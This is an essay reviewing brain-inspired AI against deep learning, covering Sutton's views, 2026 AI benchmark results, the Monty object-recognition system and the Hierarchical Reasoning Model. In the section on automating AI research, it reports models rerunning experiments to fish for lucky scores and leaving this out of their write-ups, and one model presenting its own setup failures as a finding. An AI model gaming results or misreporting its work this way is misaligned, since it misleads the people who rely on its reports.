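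Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that support Sutton. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found strong adherence to his principles, though this doesn't show that researchers were right to follow them. The other, which is better evidence, compared ways of improving reinforcement learning programs and found that general techniques for keeping training stable worked better than techniques designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

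### Why Sutton rejects LLMs

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Sutton explains why he thinks LLMs are a dead end, although engineers often cite his essay as a reason to build larger ones. An LLM learns from text what a person would say next. Sutton thinks this gives it no real goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. It also gives the model no way to find out whether it was right. When a user's reply differs from what the model predicted, its weights don't change, whereas an animal learns from surprise.

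Sutton regards LLMs as both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on human knowledge from the internet, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why engineers could not start with an LLM and then train it on experience, Sutton answered that they could in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers get locked into that approach.

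In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton called LLMs an amazing breakthrough in language but said language makes up only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, a former student with whom he had co-founded the company Oak Lab, also reject synthetic data, which companies generate for training when they run short of human text. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains so many other agents, so no simulation can prepare a system for everything. Instead, they say, an agent has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

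Their remedy for catastrophic forgetting has two parts. Ordinary training uses a single step size η for the whole network. Oak Lab wants to give each weight its own:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

The system would learn the step sizes as well as the weights. Most step sizes would end up tiny, so a new example would change a few weights and leave old skills alone. The other part is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding units with random weights during training. A standard network gets random weights only at the start, and Sutton says it gradually uses up the variety they provide.

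Javed doesn't think this would work on an existing model, since the step sizes have to develop from the beginning. He also expects the new systems to do worse than current ones at first. The plan is untested at scale, and it still relies on deep learning with a modified form of backpropagation. Sutton describes animals as an inspiration for AI but not a constraint on it. He wants machines to learn continuously from the consequences of their actions, as squirrels do, but he isn't particularly interested in reproducing a squirrel's neurons.

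### What the brain's existence proves

Supporters of brain-inspired AI often cite the brain as the one proven example of general intelligence. Because the brain is a physical system, this example shows that a physical system can be generally intelligent, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks that is impossible in principle. But it doesn't show how many other kinds of system would also work, or which would be easiest to build.

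The proof also applies only to the whole brain. The brain's success doesn't guarantee that any one feature, such as spikes, dopamine, or the layout of the cortex, will be useful when copied without the rest.

Some features of the brain probably solve problems that engineers don't have. Evolution had to produce an organ that grows from a single cell, fits through the birth canal and runs on food. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can operate billions of times a second. Computers can also run backpropagation exactly, which is hard for cells. The best method for a brain may therefore work poorly on a chip.

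A reasonable reply is that engineers face a huge number of possible designs, so it makes sense to search near one that works. How much this helps depends on whether neuroscientists can tell which of the brain's features matter, since otherwise engineers can't tell which designs are close to it. It also depends on the ability. Deep networks can already write good prose without copying the brain's language areas, so the brain is no longer the only proof that a machine could do it. But the brain is still the only working example of a system that keeps learning for decades on 20 watts.

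People who think AI doesn't need to copy the brain often mention aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. Aircraft designers left out the flapping and the feathers but copied other features of birds. Inventors had failed for centuries with flapping machines, whose wings had to provide both lift and thrust. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley proposed using a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust. Otto Lilienthal later based the curved wings of his gliders on careful measurements of birds, and the Wright brothers learned to keep their aircraft balanced by twisting the wings after watching birds fly.

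They could choose well because flight has a theory. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ ρ v² S C

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends mostly on its shape and angle. The same equation covers a sparrow and an airliner. The Wrights used an early version, and when their gliders gave too little lift they built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift on model wings and found that the accepted constant was about 50% too high. No equation of this kind exists for intelligence, so nobody can work out in advance which parts of the brain are the wings and which are the feathers. The comparison with aircraft breaks down here, and it does so for both sides. Those who want to copy the brain can't show that they have picked the right parts, and those who don't can't show that they have left out only feathers.

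Flight is also easy to recognise, unlike general intelligence. Nobody needed a benchmark to see that the Wrights' machine had left the ground. And aircraft still can't do much of what birds do. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs less than a kilogram, flew 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without stopping to eat. Studying godwits doesn't help engineers carry 300 people across an ocean, but it is probably necessary for building a machine that flies as a godwit does. Similarly, the case for copying the brain is stronger for an AI that has to be human-like than for one that only has to be human-level at useful tasks.

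### The record at the end of 2026

**Mathematics.** AI systems now solve problems that have defeated specialists for years. OpenAI's AI produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside the atomic nucleus and which is the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and there is also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the proof. A research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speed-ups by its third day (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems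 in theoretical physics.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that deep networks only rearrange what they have read. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, for a reason Sutton gave in both interviews. The rules of mathematics are known, so a system can plan with them and check each step, much as AlphaGo could. In most of life, an agent can't check its steps this way and has to learn how the world will respond.

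METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) provides similar evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August that the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities had clearly sped up. But it saw no clear change in seven long-running contests to make algorithms more efficient at tasks such as compressing text, playing chess and training small networks quickly. These included the only two contests where LLMs had contributed to the records, both about training small networks.

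**Paid work.** The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers completed for pay in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model succeeded on 41.3%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

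That is a very large gain for 13 months, and it came without any brain-inspired redesign. The index covers only work that one person can finish alone on a computer, which leaves out most jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, similarly defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but is uneven, with gaps that are getting harder to describe.

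Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has a stricter test, in which staff give models tasks from their own work and mark the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the employee standard.

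The models in the October round often made errors of judgement. Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included far too much information. Both models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding.

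"None" sounds worse than it is because Epoch drops tasks from the test once a model masters them, leaving mainly those that models still fail. For example, it had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

The weakest result is in AI research itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, given 3,000 GPU-hours each, could invent a better way to train a model after its initial training on text prediction. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods.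 Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol also reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better number by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did not fully match it either, so the models have trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

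It is hard to say how a person would have done, because SDPO is a published success and Owen and Bye did not measure how many human researchers would match it starting from scratch with the same budget. People also fish for lucky numbers when they are rewarded for scores, so this behavior is poor evidence that deep networks lack a part that brains have. A different contest gave a better result in July 2026. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that earlier models trying to speed up the training of an image classifier mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas.

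### Whether this is still deep learning alone

The systems behind these results differ a lot from the chatbots of 2022, which were text predictors with some tuning from human feedback and answered immediately.

Reinforcement learning now plays a much larger part in training. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each answer. In the simplest version, every weight then changes by

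Δw = η · (R − b) · ∂ log p / ∂w

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the average score so far, and p is the probability that the model gave to the answer it produced. If the model usually succeeds one time in four, a correct answer counts for +0.75 and a wrong one for −0.25, so the reasoning that led to correct answers becomes more likely. During this stage the model has a goal and finds out whether it was right, which are two of the things Sutton said LLMs lack. It is also the combination that Patel defended, an LLM first and experience afterwards, and the results of 2026 are good evidence for it.

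Tools let a model act. It writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. GPT-6 Astra can also work through a computer's screen as a person would, filling in forms and testing programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of such work and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

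Memory files hold notes that the model writes for later, and a related technique, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, like Astra, scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with such changes. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software around the model kept its private reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves.

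In an agent team, one copy of a model splits up a job, hands the parts to other copies, called subagents, and combines their results. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

These tests therefore don't measure deep learning alone. A deep network still does all the learning and makes the decisions, but the score reflects both the network and the software around it. Anthropic's table gives a single figure for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from better weights and how much from better tools. Critics such as Marcus can fairly say that deep networks did not get this far by themselves.

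Engineers took most of these additions, such as the Lean checker, from ordinary computing, so the need for them doesn't show that the networks lacked something from the brain. The bitter lesson also applies to the hand-built software around a model, which may become obsolete, as hand-written chess knowledge did, if networks learn to manage their own memory and divide up their own work.

The additions barely address one of Sutton's objections, that the weights of an LLM never change after release. Javed allowed one partial exception, the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model with large batches of data pooled from many users. Such updates do little for one person who wants to teach a model something specific. A model can read in a notes file that a client dislikes cluttered charts, but that doesn't make it better at drawing clear ones.

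## Copying cortical columns: learning objects through movement

Unlike Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, Hawkins has a working system. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of his company Numenta, has released software called Monty, which learns an object by moving a small sensor over its surface. Monty can add a new object without retraining on the old ones, which an LLM with frozen weights can't do. So far, though, it has only learned objects like mugs and spoons.

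### One circuit, many copies

The cortex looks much the same almost everywhere. It is a sheet a few millimetres thick, usually with six layers, and the neurons in a narrow vertical patch, called a cortical column, tend to respond to the same small area of skin or retina. Vernon Mountcastle discovered these columns in the 1950s in the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. He later proposed that the whole cortex runs one basic computation, and that one area handles vision and another language mainly because they receive different inputs. If he was right, understanding what one column does would explain most of how the whole cortex works. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, put the diameter of a column at 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. Hawkins estimates that a person has about 150,000 of them.

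Hawkins thinks that every cortical column learns whole objects, even in the first visual area. On the usual account, columns form a hierarchy and only those near the top represent whole objects. A column receives input from a patch of skin or retina far smaller than a mug, so it can only learn the whole mug through movement. He proposes that the column tracks the patch's location in a coordinate system fixed to the object (a reference frame) and stores each sensation with its location. As a fingertip slides from the rim of the mug to the handle, the column updates the location and predicts the next sensation.

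In the theory, layer 4 represents the feature that the patch is sensing, layer 6a represents its location on the object, and layer 3 represents the object itself, which stays the same while the finger moves. Layer 6b represents how the object is turned relative to the sensor, and the thalamus uses this to rotate the incoming signals. The idea for layer 6a comes from grid cells, which lie near the hippocampus and track an animal's position as it walks around a room. Hawkins suggests that the cortex does the same for positions on objects. In this Thousand Brains Theory, many columns sense the same mug at once, so the brain holds many models of it, and the columns vote on what they are touching.

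Neuroscientists disagree about whether columns are a unit of computation. Horton and Adams reviewed 50 years of research in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005) and concluded that the column had failed as a unifying principle. Their main example was the stripes in the visual cortex that respond mostly to one eye. Some species lack the stripes, they vary even between members of the same species, and nobody has found a visual ability that depends on them. The cortex is also less uniform than Mountcastle's idea suggests. The motor cortex, for example, has hardly any layer 4, the layer where Hawkins puts the sensed feature.

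People with damage to later visual areas can lose the ability to recognise objects by sight even though their first visual area still works. If columns in the first visual area had complete models of whole objects, such as a cup, it's unclear why those models wouldn't be enough for recognition.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that ample evidence supports the hierarchical account, and they still use hierarchy to explain how the brain learns to combine objects into larger ones. But they point to connections that a strict hierarchy doesn't explain. Later visual areas get some input from the eye that bypasses the first visual area, and every column checked so far seems to send output to brain areas that control movement. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, also cites evidence that some neurons represent positions relative to an object. For instance,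 some neurons in the frontal cortex of monkeys fire before the animal looks at one particular end of an object, wherever the object is. All this fits Hawkins's theory, but it would also fit a brain in which only certain areas use object-based coordinates.

### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty, which takes its name from Mountcastle, copies what columns are supposed to compute and leaves out the neurons. It has no spikes and no layers, so it could work well even if Hawkins is wrong about the cortex. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe three kinds of part:

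- A sensor module looks at a small patch of the object, 64 by 64 pixels with colour and depth. It reduces the patch to a description of one point: its location, which way the surface faces, how it curves, and its colour.
- A learning module plays the part of a column. It stores each object as a set of these points in the object's own coordinates.
- The motor system moves the sensor. It follows either requests from the learning modules or simple built-in rules, such as "follow a curved edge".

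All the parts exchange messages in one format, so an engineer can add more modules without redesigning the rest.

To teach Monty an object, the researchers give it the object's name and true rotation. Monty then scans the surface and stores points. Storing a point links a feature to a location in one step, which Leadholm and colleagues call the simplest form of Hebbian learning. Monty does not minimize an overall error or use backpropagation.

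To recognise an object, a learning module keeps thousands of hypotheses. One of them might be "this is the mug, upright, with its handle to the left, and the sensor is halfway down the side". Each has an evidence score. With a mug, recognition goes roughly like this:

1. The sensor lands on a smooth, curved surface. The module goes through every stored point on every object it knows and works out how the object would have to be turned for that point to match. The side of the mug and the side of a soup can both fit, at many rotations.
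2. The sensor moves a centimetre. Each hypothesis implies a particular rotation R, so the module uses R to convert the movement into the object's coordinates:

   new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

3. The module compares what the sensor finds with what it has stored near each new location:

   new evidence = old evidence + surface match + colour and curvature match

The surface match depends on which way the surface faces and curves, and it can be negative, while the other term can only add to the score. Another curved patch raises the scores of the mug and the can and lowers the score of a cracker box.

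4. The mug and the can are now in the lead, so the module places its two stored models on top of each other and looks for the point on the mug that is furthest from any part of the can:

   target = the point i on the mug with the largest value of minⱼ |mugᵢ − canⱼ|

If the mug and can are equally wide, a point on the mug's wall is about 0 cm from the can, while a point on the handle might be 3 cm away, so the module picks the handle.

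5. The sensor goes to where the handle should be. If it finds one, the mug's score rises and the can's falls. If not, the question stays open, because the handle could be on the other side.

Leadholm and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 the hypothesis-testing policy. Monty can use the same method to tell apart two rotations of the same object. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads by a set margin. If none does within 500 steps, it gives its best guess. If several rotations of an object stay tied for long enough, as rotations of a plain bowl around its central axis would, Monty reports that the object is symmetrical.

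Voting speeds this up when there are several sensors. Suppose one finger is on the mug's side and another is 8 cm away. For each of its leading hypotheses, the first finger's module calculates where on the object the second finger would have to be and sends that location to the second module, which raises the scores of its own hypotheses that match. Two modules therefore don't reinforce each other if both favour "mug" but place it in different locations. Adding modules considerably reduced the number of steps and left accuracy about the same.

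### How well it works

In a simulator, Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects from the YCB set, a standard collection in robotics research. Monty learned each object at 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Random guessing would name 1.3% of the objects correctly.

| Test | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
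| Same rotations, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise, and every object turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors in the sensed location, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Monty had not trained on noise or blue objects. Its score on new rotations is impressive given how few it saw during training, but it doesn't need to have seen a rotation before because step 1 calculates the rotation from the sensed surface.

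The blue test supports the claim that Monty, like people, recognises objects mostly by shape, whereas image classifiers often rely on surface texture. Colour still mattered, since accuracy fell by 15 percentage points without it. Some of the 77 objects have such similar shapes that people would also struggle to tell them apart in a single colour.

The hypothesis-testing policy, which looks the most like deliberate thought, added little. Monty got 96.4% right in a median of 28 steps with the policy, compared with 95.6% in 30 steps without it. Even without the policy, Monty moved like a fingertip and followed curved edges, so it often reached rims and handles. The policy may help more with objects that differ in only one place, but this is a guess.

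Goria, who works outside the project, reran Monty in a different simulator. Monty recognised 220 of 231 objects (95%) at familiar rotations, and 201 or 202 of 231 (87%) at random rotations with noise. These scores are only slightly lower than the originals, so the main result seems to hold up.

### The comparison with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, the kind of network that matched convolutional networks in Google's experiment. One version started from random weights. Another had already trained on 14 million labelled photographs, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the YCB objects. To make the comparison more even, they added no noise, kept Monty at a fixed viewpoint and switched off its hypothesis-testing policy.

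**Learning from few examples.** After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% of objects correctly at new rotations, compared with about 30% for the transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. The pretrained transformer learned to name objects about as quickly as Monty but was much worse at estimating their rotation, and its estimates often didn't improve until it had seen 32 rotations of each object. Monty's rotation estimates were also inaccurate, with a mean error of 46° after eight views.

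**Continual learning.** The researchers then taught each system the 77 objects one at a time, and after each new object tested it on all those it had learned so far. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, mostly because it had more similar objects to confuse. The pretrained transformer showed catastrophic forgetting.

Monty needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations to learn than the pretrained transformer did. It also used fewer operations to recognise an object at a given accuracy, and fewer still when it could move around the object.

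Whether the baseline was fair depends partly on what each system received:

| | Monty | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Each training view | Many close-up patches from the visible side, with colour and depth | One image of the whole object, with colour and depth |
| Labels | Name and true rotation | Name and true rotation |
| Passes through the views | 1 | 75 from scratch, or 25 after pretraining |
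| Built in | Three-dimensional space, the arithmetic of rotation, the sensor's position | None of these |

The last row matters most. Monty's programmers built in the assumption that objects are rigid and the rules for how rotation moves each point. A transformer has to learn both from examples, and 14 views per object are not many. Engineers usually help by training on altered copies of each image, for example with the colours shifted, but Leadholm and colleagues left this out so that both systems would have the same data. That was reasonable for testing how much a system can learn from a fixed set of views. The comparison doesn't show how well deep learning can do on the task with the usual training methods.

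They also report that the transformer never did much better than chance when trained, like Monty, on a single pass through the data. But repeating the same images takes more computation without adding new information, so the version trained for 75 passes is the fairer comparison for learning from few examples.

The continual learning test also put the transformer at a disadvantage in how it was trained. While it trained on one object, the correct answer was always the same, so it could reduce its error most easily by giving that answer to every input. The researchers used none of the usual remedies, such as mixing in stored images of earlier objects. Monty builds a separate model for each new object and leaves the others unchanged, so it forgets little. Any program that stored its examples separately for each object would have this advantage. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier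 model of this type with a fixed amount of storage also resisted forgetting. They add that Monty stored only about 4 million numbers for all 77 objects, while the transformer has about 86 million weights.

The 528 million figure comes almost entirely from the pretraining, which happens once and can serve many other tasks. Pretraining made 90 passes through 14 million photographs, while fine-tuning made 25 passes through 1,078 images. Counted the same way, the fine-tuning alone would take roughly 11,000 times as much computation as Monty's learning. That is the better figure for anyone who already has a pretrained network.

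Monty also has stronger competitors than general-purpose transformers. Robotics researchers have specialised programs for finding the position and rotation of known objects. On BOP, a benchmark for this problem, the best one has an average recall of 0.938 on images of some of the YCB objects. That score can't be compared directly with Monty's, because these programs typically start with exact 3D models of the objects, train on many more images and handle cluttered scenes. It would be useful to test Monty against them under the same conditions, and against a network designed for 3D points.

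Monty's basic method also closely resembles particle filtering, which robots have long used to find their position on a map by keeping many guesses and scoring each one as they move. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and cite a humanoid robot that recognised objects in its hand this way in 2014. An engineer could have arrived at much of Monty's design without studying the cortex, so Monty's success is weak support for Hawkins's theory of the brain.

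The paper says it does not aim to show that Monty beats every other learning system. The Thousand Brains Project's announcement, *Major Milestone Alert*, was less careful and said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". Monty did outperform them when learning from scratch with few views and when learning objects one by one, but the pretrained transformer matched it at naming objects. Sutton's bitter lesson would also predict this, since Monty's built-in geometry helps most when data is scarce.

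### From mugs to everything else

All these results come from a simulator in which one rigid object at a time sits in otherwise empty space. When Monty selects a mug's handle as its next target, the simulator moves the sensor straight there, whereas a real robot arm would have to plan a path that didn't knock the mug over. Monty received the correct name and rotation of each object during learning, and Leadholm and colleagues left learning without labels for later work. They also list moving objects, objects made of smaller objects, and actions that change the world as not covered. Monty has no language and does no abstract reasoning.

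Scale is another problem, because the computation Monty needs to recognise something grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. Knowing 7,700 objects would require about 100 times as much computation as knowing 77. Leadholm and colleagues hope to reduce this by merging models and reusing shared parts, such as one model of a handle for every mug and saucepan. The project's *Benchmark Experiments* page advises against testing Monty on large, static datasets, because it is meant to learn by interacting with its surroundings. This fits the design, but it rules out most of the standard tests for comparing Monty with deep learning at scale.

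The team has started testing Monty outside the simulator. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a history of the work, covers real-world tests, a robot hackathon and an ultrasound project. The team is also working on how Monty handles objects made of parts. In January 2026 it was debating whether to write a paper on this or spend the time on Monty itself, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026).

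Goria produced the most substantial result of 2026 on moving objects. He made four boxes that are identical on the outside but have a weight hidden in different places. Ordinary Monty can't distinguish them by touch or vision, so it scored 25%, which is chance. Goria then gave each hypothesis the equations of motion for a rigid body, and had Monty compare the flight each hypothesis predicted with the box's actual flight when thrown. After three throws, Monty identified the right box 79% of the time. On look-alike versions of seven household objects, it scored 78%.

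This shows that evidence from movement fits naturally into Monty. But Goria programmed the physics himself, so Monty learned only where each object's weight was. A separate program using the same equations did about as well as the built-in version if it rechecked Monty's hypotheses after every throw. It scored 84% on the boxes and 77% on the household objects, and the differences from the built-in version could be chance. When the objects had no labels, the system correctly sorted the boxes into four kinds, but it counted nine kinds of mustard bottle where there were four. The Thousand Brains Project has its own plan for modelling how objects behave, but Goria reports that, to his knowledge, nobody has implemented it yet.

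In *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference*, Bose (2026) argues that Monty should be more like the brain and use the order in which a finger meets an object's features, which it currently ignores. He proposes representing this information in the order of spikes. In his tests on synthetic data, the spike-based method always distinguished objects that had the same features in different arrangements, while a method that simply added the features up scored 51%, about chance. But Monty also checks each feature against a location, so it should be able to distinguish those arrangements too. Ignoring order is also useful, because a mug is the same object whichever way the finger moves across it. Bose has not yet tested his method on the YCB objects.

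The hardest question for the theory is how any of this leads to abstract thought. People asked the Thousand Brains Project team about this, and about how soon Monty would learn language, in the public question session *Meet Monty 2026* (2025). The theory holds that the cortex uses reference frames for everything, including ideas about society and mathematics, so thinking is a kind of movement through a space of concepts. There is some evidence for this. In 2016 Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens scanned people who were imagining changes to a cartoon bird's neck and legs, and found a pattern like that of grid cells, as if the people were moving across a map with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other.

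In that experiment the researchers chose the two axes. Nobody knows what the axes would be for democracy or prime numbers, or what would count as a movement along them. Monty's programmers give it three dimensions and an exact measurement of every movement. To handle abstract ideas, it would have to find the right dimensions itself, and it has no method for doing that.

In Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, Hawkins argues that his approach and deep learning will coexist. He thinks LLMs may outdo people at language as calculators do at arithmetic, while machines that work in the physical world will need to learn through movement. He also argues that deep learning can't discover new knowledge, because finding out whether there is life on Mars means going there to look. That is a fair point about questions that need new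 observations, but it doesn't hold for mathematics, where deep networks made important discoveries in 2026 without any physical experience. Either mathematics doesn't need reference frames or a network can acquire something like them from text. A transformer learned a map of the Othello board from lists of moves, which suggests that acquiring them from text is at least possible.

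## Copying the brain's fast and slow processing

Monty avoids backpropagation, but the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is an ordinary deep network with an idea from the brain added. It consists mainly of two small transformers, one of which updates less often than the other, just as some areas of the cortex work more slowly than others. In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) reported that HRM, with only 27 million weights, had beaten several well-known LLMs on ARC-AGI puzzles, including DeepSeek R1, which is about 25,000 times its size. Posts about the paper on X got over four million views, and several groups then tested which parts of HRM mattered.

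### How the model works

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do in a row before it answers. LLMs get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues call written reasoning "a crutch" and want the network to do these steps internally, since people can follow a long train of thought without putting it into words.

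HRM takes in a whole puzzle, such as a Sudoku grid, and gives the whole completed grid as its answer:

1. An input layer turns the puzzle into lists of numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its state, z_L, several times while the slow module's state, z_H, stays fixed:

   z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

3. The slow module then updates once, using what the fast module has worked out:

   z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

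4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and an output layer turns z_H into an answer. This completes one segment.
5. An outer loop runs further segments, up to 16, each starting from the states that the last one left behind.

A network that keeps repeating one step tends to settle, after which more steps change nothing. HRM avoids this by running two modules at different speeds. Each update of the slow module gives the fast module a slightly different problem, so the fast module has to start working again. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that every HRM experiment used two fast steps per slow step and two rounds per segment. That makes six updates per segment, and each module has four layers, so 16 segments come to 384 layers of computation.

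Three features of the training matter for what follows.

The network gives an answer at the end of each segment, and training immediately adjusts the weights to reduce the error in that answer. The network therefore learns to improve whatever state a segment receives.

**The one-step gradient.** Backpropagation through a loop normally has to retrace every step, which means storing every intermediate state. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that brains do this. HRM backpropagates only through the last fast step and the last slow step of each segment. The justification assumes that the state has reached a fixed point, z*, which another step F would leave unchanged. The effect of the weights θ on z* is then

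∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ ≈ ∂F/∂θ

Here I is the identity matrix, and J measures how strongly a small change in the state affects the next state. HRM leaves out the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which is reasonable if J is small.

The halting signal is an extra output that estimates the value of stopping now and the value of continuing. Stopping earns 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while continuing earns what the network expects to get later. The network stops when the estimate for stopping is higher. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the released code almost always runs every segment at test time, so the network rarely decides how long to think, as a person would. Accuracy did not improve when they switched the signal on for testing. The signal mostly saves time in training.

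HRM also needs special preparation for ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. HRM processes each pair separately, so a program attaches an identifier that the network learns to associate with the puzzle's rule. The program also makes up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. HRM trains on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the test answers. At test time, it receives the new grid and the identifier and solves all the altered copies. The program then undoes the alterations and submits the two most common answers.

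### Which brain findings it cites

Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones. They also point to the brain's slow theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30–100). They add that feedback connections let the brain refine its first impressions. They link feedback after every segment to findings that brain rhythms control when learning happens, and the halting signal to the distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow deliberation.

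The links between HRM's modules and brain rhythms are loose. Gamma waves are roughly 4 to 25 times as fast as theta waves, while HRM's fast module runs only twice for each slow step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

They also compared a trained HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions the activity varies in:

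PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. PR is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and 10 if it is spread equally over ten. In mice, PR is about 2.25 times as large in higher brain areas as in lower ones. In the trained HRM, PR was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3. Both were near 41 before training, so the difference came from learning. Wang and colleagues stress that the evidence is only correlational, and they did not test whether HRM needs this difference to solve puzzles.

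### What ARC Prize found

The main claim was that HRM scored about 41% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles and nothing else. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5%. HRM also solved many hard Sudokus and mazes on which the LLMs scored zero.

Two of the claims understate the training data behind HRM's results. HRM trained on 960 puzzles, but it saw up to 1,000 versions of each. According to the abstract, HRM solves Sudoku nearly perfectly after training on 1,000 examples, but with that many it solved 55% of the hardest set. The near-perfect results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles.

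In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported an independent test of HRM. The model scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a cost of $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on 120 hidden puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model and thought a model overfitted to the public puzzles might have scored 10% or less. It did not consider the 2% on ARC-AGI-2 meaningful progress.

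ARC Prize then ran ablations, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it.

ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a plain transformer that had the same number of weights, and kept the rest of HRM's training process. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. Even that gap may not all be due to the hierarchy, because nobody had tuned the transformer and HRM did more computation with its weights. ARC Prize also found that either increasing or decreasing the number of fast and slow steps made HRM worse.

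Wang and colleagues had reported a much bigger gap, with a plain transformer scoring 21%, about half of HRM's score. They described this as a success for the hierarchical design, but their transformer also lacked HRM's outer loop.

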